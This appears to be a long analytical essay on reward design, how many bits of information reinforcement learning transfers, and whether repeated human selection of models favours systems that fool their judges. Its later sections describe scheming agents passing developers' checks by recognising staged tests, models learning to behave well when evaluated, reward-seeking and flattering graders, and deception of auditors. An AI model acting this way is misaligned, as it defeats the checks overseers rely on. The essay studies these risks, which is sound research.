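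More than half of the 30 experts submitted a reward that failed to express the task in every layout. Most had rated each situation as good or bad and forgotten that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One expert gave 0.3 points for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best strategy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink for the rest of the game.

All the experts had the same goal, so the differences between their rewards contain no information about goals. Picking one of the 5,196 rewards takes up to 12.3 bits, and here every bit reflected the algorithm, the experts' habits or their mistakes. The same can happen when an engineer adjusts the weights in a verifier until a run improves. Closing a leak should depend less on the algorithm, because a stored answer is a leak whichever algorithm is used. Booth and colleagues studied only one simple game,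 which had a clear measure of success that many real tasks lack.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a more direct way to bring people's wishes into reward design. A person ranks several patterns of behaviour by preference, and a measure compares this ranking with the one the reward produces. The measure can show that a reward conflicts with the person's wishes whatever the algorithm does, but it may mislead if the stated preferences do not match what the person really believes.

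*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes and revises the rewards for simulated robots. The researchers tested 30 variations of the procedure, many of them their own ideas, and only four clearly helped. Each additional round of revision tended to help less, probably because most rounds only adjusted the weights of existing reward terms.

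Two of the researchers also watched the trained robots and rated their movements. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned at least 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters found the movements of all nine unnatural. On another benchmark, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch although it once pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Task descriptions usually specify what a robot should achieve but omit much of how it should move. The raters agreed less about whether a movement was natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed its task (0.83).

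Their inspection also showed that a model acting as judge had scored video clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and that some task descriptions were inaccurate. The study is small, with only two raters, but it shows why someone has to look at the attempts before a patch can reflect what people wanted.

### When the verifier is a proof checker

A proof checker such as Lean needs much less repair. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, so nobody has to tighten tolerances or judge writing style. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* distinguishes results that a computer can confirm on its own from those that an expert must certify.

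The AlphaEvolve study contains both kinds. One of its problems concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were harder, and the researchers had to check them by hand.

Even with a perfect checker, people still choose the statement to prove and translate it into formal language. Suppose the payroll company asks for a date function with a proof that its result is never negative. A function that always returns 0 meets this requirement, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The engineer then has to repeat the earlier repair cycle, correcting the statement instead of the checker. The new statement might require the result to equal the number of midnights between the two dates. Most of its text would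 define the calendar, which is information about the task, but a reader could learn something about the company from the demand for an exact count.

The choice of problems also reveals what people care about. According to OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 conversation between Tao and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, AI is especially helpful where verification is strong, while frontier research still depends on people setting goals carefully. If Georgiev and colleagues had picked their 67 problems from a list of 1,000, their choice could have carried up to about 350 bits of information, much of it about what mathematicians find interesting. A developer who adds problems after seeing which ones the system can solve passes on this kind of information during the outer loop, even if she never changes the checker.

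## Why a few bits can change behaviour a great deal

The verifier's verdicts can carry far more information than people's choices of runs and checkpoints and their repairs to the verifier, but still very little compared with the text a model reads. Training on these verdicts nevertheless changes models quickly. The reason is also relevant to how much the far fewer bits from people can change a model's behaviour.

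### One bit per attempt

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from an AI company, explains how much a model can learn from one graded attempt. The argument covers policy-gradient methods, the family that includes Group Relative Policy Optimization. In its simplest form, the update after an attempt is a product:

update = S · Adv.

S is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the attempt more likely. Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better or worse than average the attempt scored. The training procedure can calculate S without knowing how the verifier V grades, so only the advantage carries news about V. By the data-processing inequality,

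I(update; V | history) ≤ H(Adv),

where the history covers all training up to that point. When the verifier only passes or fails attempts, k attempts at a question produce k verdicts, which can carry at most k bits. The limit of one bit per attempt holds however long the attempt is and however many parameters the model has.

An attempt yields a full bit only if the model passes half the time. It yields 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent.

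In one of its maths experiments, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the verdicts on those attempts could carry at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so the limit was 5.3 million bits, or about 0.67 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photographs.

Text supplies information much faster, because the model can compare each prediction with the actual next token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the maximum at about 16 bits per token for a model that knows nothing yet, and about 3 bits for most of training. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its verdict, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that writes a million tokens per task gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

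The outer loop supplies even less information. At the payroll company, five rounds of picks supply 36.6 bits, about one part in 145,000 of the limit for R1-Zero. A year of patches supplies 12,000 bits, about 0.2 percent of that limit.

### What finer-grained rewards change

These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. They also assume a single score at the end of each attempt. If the payroll company's verifier gave partial credit for each of its twenty tests, a score would have 21 possible values and could carry up to 4.4 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model might learn much more from each attempt if the algorithm also trained it to predict its surroundings.

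A verifier can also grade the steps of a solution. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with arithmetic word problems whose correct steps they knew, because a program had generated them. Their reward was

R = α · (score for the answer) + (1 − α) · (score for the steps).

Including the steps raised first-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5 percent on problems harder than those in training, and reduced the number of correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. A weight of 0.2 on the answer and 0.8 on the steps gave the best balance among the mixtures tested.

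On-policy distillation grades every token. The model being trained, the student, writes an attempt, and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. A longer attempt can therefore provide more bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* tested this by training a model on maths with ordinary verdicts for 70 steps, then using it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps.

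This speed has a drawback for a developer who wants to keep information about people out of a system. A teacher model trained on human text can pass on its habits and assumptions with every token it grades, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit.

### Reasoning with thirteen trained parameters

Ordinary verdicts also produce large gains. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by 62 points, although its verdicts could carry less than a megabyte of information. The parameters barely move during such training. Verma compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and found that the main parts of the network had changed by about 0.1 percent. No parameter had moved by more than 1 percent of the typical spread of values in its group.

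Developers can therefore freeze the original parameters and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the smallest standard adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model had about 3 million parameters, and training it on verdicts worked as well as training the full model.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. A language model does most of its work with large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each matrix W with

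W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the few directions in which W acts most strongly, and the training procedure calculates them from W. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much each random matrix contributes. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. It scored 76 percent before this training. With 13 trained parameters it reached 91 percent, and with 120 it reached 95. Even a single parameter added about 4 points. Training the model to imitate worked solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 with 120.

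Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each are 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Anyone who has the starting model and the fixed random matrices can rebuild the trained model from those 208 bits, so they contain everything the model learned from up to 90,000 verdicts. The 208-bit limit also covers the researchers' choice among seven learning rates, which affected the model only through the 13 parameters. It doesn't cover the design of the method, which the researchers adjusted in other experiments.

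Part of the gain may depend on how the researchers ran the test. In a second set of experiments, they list a GSM8K score of 88.2 percent for the same untrained model, and training 13 parameters raised it only to 91.8. Harder tests showed larger gains. On problems from the AMC, an American maths competition, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 54.5 percent, compared with 62.5 when all the parameters were trained. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and training fewer than five barely helped them. All these results concern maths, and Morris and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

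### What a small update guarantees

Small updates also make it possible to prove that a model will do well on new problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses the same kind of reasoning as Arora and Zhang, but with a compressed update instead of the message to Rip van Winkle. There are few short updates, so one that does well on many training problems is unlikely to have done so by luck.

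The researchers first trained a four-billion-parameter model against a verifier, using a fairly large adapter. This model then served as the teacher for a student with only 3,984 trainable parameters. They rounded each of these to one of five values and compressed the result. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' performance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m) − √(ln(3/δ) / 2m₀),

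where C is the size of the compressed update in bits and m the number of training problems. To measure accuracy, the researchers sampled m₀ = 4,096 of these problems and had the student attempt each one n = 64 times. They set δ to 5 percent. The last column of the table applies the formula to their figures.

| Domain | Training problems | Update size in bits | Most that true accuracy can fall below measured accuracy |
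|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

In every domain, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent higher than the untrained model's measured accuracy. The largest of these updates takes up just under 1,000 bytes.

The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. The sizes also measure how short a description of the finished change can be, but finding that change took much more information. Each teacher made about 100,000 graded attempts and then graded its student token by token.

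An update can also affect behaviour that nobody trained. When Zhu and colleagues tested the maths student on general-knowledge questions, its guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points higher than the untrained model's accuracy. Part of the gain may have come from the format of the final answer, which was the same in both domains.

### Why so few bits are enough

One explanation is that the few bits in a verdict are all relevant to the task, because they concern only whether the attempt succeeded. By contrast, a model that learns to predict text has to predict all of it, including, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's example, the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board. Most of the bits in that text don't make the model better at maths.

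Morris and colleagues use this idea to explain why imitation did worse in their experiments. A worked solution contains both the reasoning that matters and incidental wording, and nothing marks which is which, so the model has to store both. When the model learns from verdicts instead, the features that lead to success correlate with high rewards over many attempts, while the effects of the other features tend to cancel out.

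Most of the ability must already have been in the model, because 26 bytes, however well aimed, are too few to hold a course in arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after using adapters of less than 0.5 percent of the original size to reproduce the accuracy of four models trained by reinforcement learning. The gains from random rewards also point to existing abilities.

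Most developers' training data is too large and too poorly documented to show what a model knew before reinforcement learning. *Echo Chamber* (2025) therefore trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on known mixtures of maths texts and question-answer collections. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the relevant material is missing. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on computer-generated word problems, in which the same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The models saw problems of up to 20 arithmetic operations in one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in another. The researchers varied how common the second setting's problems were, then applied the same reinforcement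 learning to every model, with half of the problems from each setting.

Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to the second setting when that setting had made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the original training data. When it had made up 1 percent, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. The verifier, the problems and the number of attempts were the same in each case, so the difference came from what the models had learned beforehand.

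### A full library and an empty one

Suppose a library has 1,024 numbered books. Ten bits are enough to specify any one of them, and a visitor who gives the librarian that number receives a whole book containing millions of bits. The text was already on the shelf, so the same ten bits would retrieve nothing from an empty library.

Selecting among things a model already does follows the same arithmetic. If a share p of its attempts has some trait, and training shifts the model to produce only attempts of that kind, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new attempts and the old ones is

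D = log₂(1/p).

Selecting for a trait found in one attempt out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and selecting for a rarer trait takes more. If no attempt ever has the trait, the verifier can't reward it.

The experiments above concern maths, code and factual questions, so extending their results to human approval is an inference. Human text includes reviews, apologies, exam feedback and flattery, so a model pretrained on it has probably formed some concept of what pleases a reader. Suppose the engineer at the payroll company keeps the checkpoint that explains its programs most confidently, meaning to choose a style of explanation. Her choice conveys only a few bits. But if that checkpoint differs from the others because it relies more on the concept of pleasing a reader, her choice also brings in other behaviour the model learned to associate with that concept in pretraining, such as hiding doubts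 or agreeing with mistakes.

Now suppose she chooses between two checkpoints of a system that started from random parameters and trained only on formal proofs. One writes short proofs and the other writes long ones, and she keeps the first because she has to read the proofs. Her choice can still carry one bit about her, but the system has no concept of a tired reader that the bit could select. The choice changes only how the system writes proofs.

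A system that starts with no knowledge can learn a great deal from verdicts on millions of attempts, but it learns only about what those verdicts depend on. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, Google DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari games learned by reinforcement learning and far surpassed human players. They also remained narrow, and the Go program could not have played even noughts and crosses.

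The grader can also bring in knowledge of people, as the language model that judged messages in Gaia2 did. A system trained from scratch is therefore isolated from human concepts only to the extent that its graders are. If a language model graded such a system five million times, its verdicts could carry up to five million bits, some of them about human taste. A teacher that graded every token could pass on far more.

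### What would count against this account

Some evidence already rules out the simplest version, in which reinforcement learning only retrieves abilities the model already has. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14. The models improved even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved before in 128 tries. On problems beyond the original range, the share solved at least once in 128 tries rose by up to 42 percentage points. The models had learned to combine familiar steps into longer solutions that the starting model did not produce.

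A system trained from scratch might likewise combine pieces of domain knowledge into something that works like a model of its judges. Reinforcement learning failed in settings the models had never seen, which suggests that this would be difficult without some human material to start from. But those models were small and the problems artificial, so the result is weak evidence about a large system after years of training.

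The account would be much less plausible if, after a few selections, a system trained only on formal problems, with no language model among its graders, began to behave differently when people were checking its work. It would also be weakened if very small updates worked just as well in models that had never seen similar material. The difference between Qwen and Llama fits the account if Qwen saw more problems like those in the tests, but Morris and colleagues note that the models' architecture could also explain it.

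The claim about pretrained models could also fail if selecting for confident explanations made a model's explanations more confident but did not change its flattery or its honesty about doubts. There would then be little reason to think that the selection had picked out a general concept of approval. A researcher could test this by making the same selection in two models of equal size, one pretrained on human text and the other on formal problems, and then measuring traits that were not used in the selection.

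Such an experiment would need to report the bits transferred and the change in behaviour separately, because neither determines the other. Morris and colleagues compared two methods that each had a limit of 208 bits with 13 trained parameters, yet training on verdicts raised accuracy by 15 points and imitation raised it by 7. The size of the parameter change doesn't reliably measure the change in behaviour either. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) found that on-policy distillation consistently needed smaller parameter changes than reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

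A system may also receive information that it cannot use. For example, an encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) distinguishes between receiving information and being able to use it when analysing what a model can carry over from one task to another.

For the payroll company's release, the engineer could report that her choice of one checkpoint from 160 carried at most 7.3 bits of information. In a separate column, she could list how the chosen model differs from the others in accuracy, style, expressions of doubt and agreement with a user's mistakes.

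## Whether repeated selection favours systems that fool their judges

An engineer who keeps the checkpoint with the most confident explanations may get better programs or programs whose mistakes are harder to spot. Anyone who chooses models by inspecting them runs this risk, because the faulty models that survive are those whose faults the inspectors missed. Each time people reject a model and try again, there is another chance that they will accept one with a fault they missed. How much this matters depends on what information the model has about its inspectors and on what the developer does after a rejection.

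### What makes an audit good evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant expect approval to be weaker evidence of quality when a system models its judges. To see how much weaker it can be, suppose a system at the payroll company writes 1,000 programs for a hard task and 100 are correct. The manager approves 90 percent of the correct programs and 10 percent of the faulty ones, or 90 of each, so half of the approved programs are correct. A second system is no better at programming but has learned what the manager looks for, and he approves 60 percent of its faulty programs. He still approves 90 correct programs but also 540 faulty ones, so only one in seven approved programs is correct. With the first system, the manager's verdict on a program gives 0.21 bits of information about whether it is correct, compared with 0.03 bits with the second.

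A system could also use its knowledge of people to do better work. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that a transit design from such a system would be good in many ways. They worry about the cases where people's approval doesn't match the quality of the design. People assess the design by their own judgement, with no separate measure of what they really want, so they can't tell from the assessment that the system has followed their judgement too closely. People prefer not to be fooled, and a system could learn that preference too, but then the developer is relying on the system having learned exactly the right thing.

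Kumar and Garrabrant compare the audit to an exam and the human model to past papers. An exam score is a fairly good measure of what a student knows if the student has studied the material. A student who has studied only past papers can also score highly, but the score becomes a worse measure of their knowledge as it rises.

One objection is that an audit checks whether a system does what people want, so any system that passes must contain some information about what people want. That information is already part of a model of humans, so no useful system could be fully independent of its auditors.

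This is right about the information, but a system can contain information about people without having a model of them, and much of that information does an audit no harm. A program that counts days correctly agrees with the manager's verdicts because both follow the calendar. The harmful information is about his mistakes, for example that he seldom checks leap years when the comments are neat. Let J be his blind spots, meaning the faulty programs he would approve. A system can count days perfectly and contain no information about J.

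How much a system learns about people also depends on its task. Designing transistors requires little knowledge of people and writing advertisements requires a lot, whether a person or a program grades the work. If a person gave exactly the same verdicts as a program, training would produce the same model. But if people grade the system's reasoning as well as its results, their verdicts also reflect how they think reasoning should go. For a system that designs transistors, this could be most of the information about people it receives. Checking the reasoning can also expose faults that don't show in the results, so a developer who skips it to limit what the system learns about people gives up some safety.

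A system's internals may also be easier to inspect if its subject matter doesn't include people. Honest persuasion and manipulation draw on the same knowledge of people, so an inspector may be unable to tell which one a system is doing. It should be easier to tell whether a system that designs transistors is modelling people at all. If the developer's tools can find such a model inside it, she has a warning before any deception takes place.

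A developer can also test how much her judges' weaknesses matter. The payroll company could ask one group of judges to choose among checkpoints, with only two minutes to assess each program, and then ask careful judges who took no part in the choice to check the chosen model's programs. If the careful judges find few serious faults, the selection process can tolerate at least that much bad judgement. The test can't reveal mistakes that both groups make.

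### Rejecting and debugging

Repeated selection can favour systems that fool their judges even when those systems are built without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant describe auditors who reject a strange or flawed design in a trial and then try to debug the system that produced it. Over several versions, this removes the faults that auditors notice and leaves the ones they miss. The process therefore favours outputs that pass, even if every version starts with no information about the auditors. Developers who reuse a test set put the same kind of pressure on their models.

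They call this repeated selection outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker than the pressure inside training. People only occasionally reject a version, while a system with a human model optimises against its model of the judges far more often during training.

The difference in frequency is large, but the outer loop could still be harmful because a few bits can change behaviour a great deal. It also matters whether the developer uses a verdict to change a model or only to decide whether to keep it.

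### Saving the test for the end

A thought experiment shows how the two uses differ. A model is aligned here if it pursues what its developers want, and misaligned otherwise. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10 percent of them work. She also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.

She could train against the test by adding a penalty for failing it. Suppose every misaligned model that fails has parameters very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training will then probably make that small change, since it removes the penalty without requiring the model to become aligned. If nearly every model ends up passing, a model that passes has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the same as before the test.

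Alternatively, she could leave the test out of training. She would train a model on a randomly chosen idea, test it at the end, and if it failed, throw it away and start again with another idea. Out of 1,000 such models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would pass, so the model she keeps would have a 50 percent chance of being aligned. On average, she would have to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

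Each test result carries

h(0.18) − h(0.10) = 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits

about whether the model is aligned, where h is again the entropy of a bent coin and 0.18 is the share of models that pass. This is less than half of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty she started with, yet it raises the probability of alignment from 10 to 50 percent when the result is a pass.

The 10 percent figure for training against the test is a guess, because the penalty could also steer a model towards alignment. The 50 percent figure follows exactly from the assumptions and doesn't depend on how many models she has rejected. As long as every candidate is a fresh, independent draw, a model that passes after twenty others have failed is as likely to be aligned as if it had been the first one tested. Selection favours misaligned models that the test misses over those it catches, but it favours aligned models just as strongly,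 so repeating the process does not make the survivors worse.

Developers rarely work this way. They use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score, not just a passing one. The top score is partly luck. If a score is the sum of quality and error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of the winner's lead is error. The winner is still better than a typical candidate. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the winner's lead may be mostly error.

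### When the test is weak or the ideas are bad

The result also depends heavily on what share of models are aligned before testing. Suppose only 1 percent are, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Passing then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 percent. If the pass rates are 90 and 45 percent, each test result gives less than 0.01 bits of information about whether the model is aligned.

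Several tests can do better than one. A model that passes two tests of the original quality has a 90 percent probability of being aligned, though the developer will need about eleven models to find one that passes both. With tests of the weaker quality and the 1 percent starting rate, she would need seven different tests to bring the probability above half. These figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes, but tests that one team designs are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

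The candidates may also not be independent, because the same people usually think of all the ideas and two runs may differ in only a few settings. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 20 percent of her ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10 percent, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it more likely that none of her ideas work. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only a 19 percent chance of being aligned. A long series of rejections should lower her confidence in the model that finally passes, even though she has never trained against the test.

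### When to train on a warning signal

A developer who never trains on a signal of alignment may also miss a chance to produce better models. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows the trade-off when written in odds:

odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned).

The fraction in brackets measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model, and the last factor is how common aligned models are to begin with. Training on the signal usually makes the fraction smaller, but if it also makes aligned models common enough to compensate, the developer is still better off. The last row of the table uses invented percentages to show such a case.

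| Use of the test | Models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved for the end | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Saved for the end, with a weak test and worse ideas | 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% |
| Trained against, with no benefit | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Trained on early, with some benefit | 40% | 90% | 30% | 67% |

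This could happen if the signal works best early in training, when the model may be unable to fake a test that it could easily fake later. Similarly, a young child's answers to simple questions about right and wrong may reveal a lot, while an adult can easily give the expected answer. If traits acquired early tend to last, the developer may do better to train on the signal while it is still hard to fake, even though she will learn little from using the test on the finished model.

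If a developer can afford only one full training run and her model fails a test she saved for the end, she learns that something is probably wrong but has no replacement. She might get more out of the test by using it on small trial runs and dropping the ideas whose models often fail. This is better than repeatedly drawing ideas at random, because she learns from the failures.

Selecting for some signals makes alignment less likely. Suppose a developer prefers models that report few of their own mistakes. A mostly aligned model may honestly admit its small faults, while a misaligned one admits none, so her preference would favour the misaligned model.

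Whether a developer should train on such signals depends on how training changes both the pass rates and the share of aligned models, so no general rule for or against it is enough. Nobody can measure that share directly without a reliable way of recognising alignment, which is what the test was supposed to approximate.

### Repairing a model after each rejection

Kumar and Garrabrant's auditors debug a flawed system instead of discarding it and starting again. Each new version is therefore a modification of one that failed, so calculations that assume independent draws no longer apply.

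In the thought experiment with 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass at the first attempt, while 10 aligned and 810 misaligned ones fail. If the developer then repairs each failed model until it passes, some repairs may remove the underlying fault, and others only the sign of it that the test detects. If repairs remove the fault in one in five of the failed misaligned models, 262 of the 1,000 models end up aligned, or 26 percent. If every repair is superficial, the share is 10 percent, the same as when she trains against the test. About half of the repairs would have to remove the fault to match the 50 percent she gets by discarding the failed models.

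The manager at the payroll company might reject a model because its programs ignore leap years. The engineer adds tests with dates in 2024 and 2028 and trains it again. The next version passes the manager's inspection, either because it has learned the rule or because it handles those two years as special cases. He can't tell which by checking the same two years, but he may be able to by trying 2100, which is not a leap year.

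Explaining why a model was rejected makes a real repair more likely, but it can also help a faulty model pass. A bare "rejected" gives the engineer at most one bit of information, so they have to guess what was wrong. "Rejected because it ignores leap years" identifies the fault, and also shows exactly what the next version must get right to pass. Developers who want to keep repairing models can limit this risk by keeping some checks out of the repair cycle and using them only at the end.

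Whether the outer loop is as gentle as Kumar and Garrabrant suggest therefore depends on how people use it. Choosing among finished runs is close to independent sampling, but patching one line of models for months in response to the same few auditors is much closer to training against those auditors, though slower.

### Which motives survive developers' checks

Some kinds of misaligned model are much better at passing a test than others, a difference the thought experiment leaves out. The behavioural selection model, a theory of what drives an AI system's decisions, is meant to predict which kinds will survive. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside a system led to rewarded behaviour, so the finished system should contain patterns whose effects on behaviour helped to preserve them. In this theory, a motive is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a certain outcome.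 It need not involve feelings or a long-term plan.

Take again the coding agent whose reward combines passed tests with a reward model's score. Several different motives could earn it the highest reward:

- **Reward-seeking:** the agent does whatever it expects to raise its reward.
- **Scheming:** the agent aims at something that lies beyond training, such as gaining resources after release, and earns reward because it has to get through training first.
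- **A patchwork of habits:** the agent passes the tests in one situation and flatters the grader in another, with no single aim behind the two.

Different motives that each fit the reward perfectly produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward cannot separate them. They may lead to very different behaviour after release. An agent with the motive that developers intended, such as following instructions, may even earn less if the reward has flaws, because it gives up some reward by refusing to exploit them.

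Developers, however, examine a model after training and before releasing it. If they dislike what they find, they change the training and try again. They can, for example, offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, making sure that the offer is real and that the agent has reason to believe it. A reward-seeking agent accepts, even though this will lead developers to train the tendency away. An agent that is a patchwork of habits may fail other checks, because habits that fit the training tasks can work badly on unfamiliar ones. The checks therefore count against both kinds of agent, although the training reward favoured them.

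An agent with the intended motive passes these checks, but a scheming agent may pass them too. It can pursue its aim only if developers release it, so it has a reason to turn down the offer.

In an invented example, 100 candidates include 90 reward-seekers or patchworks, 8 with the intended motive and 2 schemers. The checks remove 95 percent of the reward-seekers and patchworks but none of the others. Among the survivors, the share with the intended motive rises from 8 to 55 percent, and the share of schemers rises from 2 to 14 percent. The typical survivor is much better than the typical original candidate, but the ratio of intended motives to scheming is still 4 to 1.

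Schemers would not always pass selection, because they have to recognise when they are being tested. One that mistakes a staged opportunity to misbehave for a real one gives itself away, and an agent with a poor understanding of its situation would make this mistake often. Developers who can read the agent's reasoning have another chance to notice the scheming.

Developers whose models repeatedly fail a check may also be tempted to train on material that closely resembles it. A model may then learn to behave well whenever a situation looks like an evaluation, or get better at recognising evaluations. This seems to have happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Good results on the same check are then weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

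The theory leaves out much that shapes a system's motives. Models carry over habits from pretraining, and many finish reinforcement learning without using exploits that would have brought more reward, because they never tried them. A penalty early in training may also stop a model from ever exploring an exploit that would later have increased its reward. Systems that reflect on their aims, or keep memories and share them, may also change after release in ways that no check during development could select for.

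Animal breeding is a more hopeful comparison, because breeders select on what they can observe and have produced animals that really are tame. If careful people bred animals for friendliness over many generations, the animals might well be friendly in all ordinary circumstances, and the method might fail only when they became far more capable than the original stock. But breeders don't have to worry that a dog is behaving well in order to be chosen for breeding and plans to stop afterwards, so the comparison is more reassuring about AI systems that know little about how people select them than about those that know a lot.

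### Lucky errors and deliberate deception

A system can pass an audit it should have failed without knowing anything about the auditors. If the manager approves one faulty program in ten, some faulty programs will pass by luck. Selecting one of them takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, by the formula for selecting a rare trait, and ordinary rejection and retrying can easily supply that much.

Fooling a judge repeatedly by luck is much harder than fooling him once. Suppose he holds 20 audits on different subjects, a faulty model has a one-in-ten chance of passing each, and his mistakes in one are unrelated to his mistakes in the others. A faulty model then has one chance in 10²⁰ of passing them all, so finding such a model by selection takes 66 bits. Five rounds of choosing among 160 checkpoints provide 36.6 bits, enough for only eleven of these audits.

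The calculation changes if his mistakes follow a pattern. If neat comments always make him less careful, a model that writes them has an advantage in every audit, and a few bits are enough to select that trait. Users' preference for agreeable answers similarly affected the choice of the GPT-4o update. Blind selection is most dangerous where judges have the same weakness every time. The model doesn't need to represent that weakness, and the neat comments may have begun as an accident of one random seed.

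Deliberate deception also requires the system to represent what the judges know and how they will react, and to use this to choose what to show them. A system that can do this doesn't have to be selected separately for each mistake, because the same knowledge helps it pass audits it has never encountered. A model pretrained on human text already has much of this knowledge, but a system that has learned only from formal proofs would first have to acquire it. It would learn little about J from repeated rejection, because most verdicts also depend on the quality of the work.

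The two failures call for different checks. An error that got past the judges by luck stays the same whether or not anyone is looking, so new judges with different habits or a fresh set of tasks have a good chance of exposing it. A deceptive system may adapt to the new judges, so the developer has to compare its behaviour when it expects an inspection with its behaviour when it does not, or look inside it for signs of reasoning about inspections.

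Inspecting a model's internals has an advantage over judging its behaviour, because a model may choose its answers to suit an inspector but probably has much less control over the detailed calculations that produce them. Even so, a developer who keeps rejecting models until one passes a test of its internals may end up with a model whose problems the test happens to miss, as can happen with any fixed test.

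### A simulation of selection over generations

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a computer simulation to show how far blind selection can go. It represents a model as a collection of beliefs, each of which is a pair of numbers. The first is the belief's true value, v, which is positive if the belief does good and negative if it does harm. The second is its alignment signal, a, which determines how much the belief helps on a test. A belief counts as deceptive if v is negative and a is positive. The simulated models have no knowledge of their judges, so these deceptive beliefs are lucky errors in the terms used above.

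In the simplest version, each test question activates a random selection of beliefs, and a model's score F is the average signal of those it activates. Models with higher scores get more copies in the next generation. The chance that a model becomes a parent is proportional to

e^(βF),

where β sets the strength of selection.

Eicher draws the two numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a correlation ρ between them. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

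R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

With no correlation, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive, meaning that they do harm while raising the score. The share falls to 17 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and reaches zero only at 1. At 0.8, which would be an excellent correlation for most tests, it is still about 10 percent.

After selection with no correlation, the average share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25 percent to 34.7 percent. With perfect correlation, it fell to zero. The difference was not visible in the test scores. Models averaged about 0.39 to 0.43 whatever the correlation, while their average true value ranged from −0.03 to 0.40. The strength of selection mainly affected how quickly the population settled and had little effect on where it ended up.

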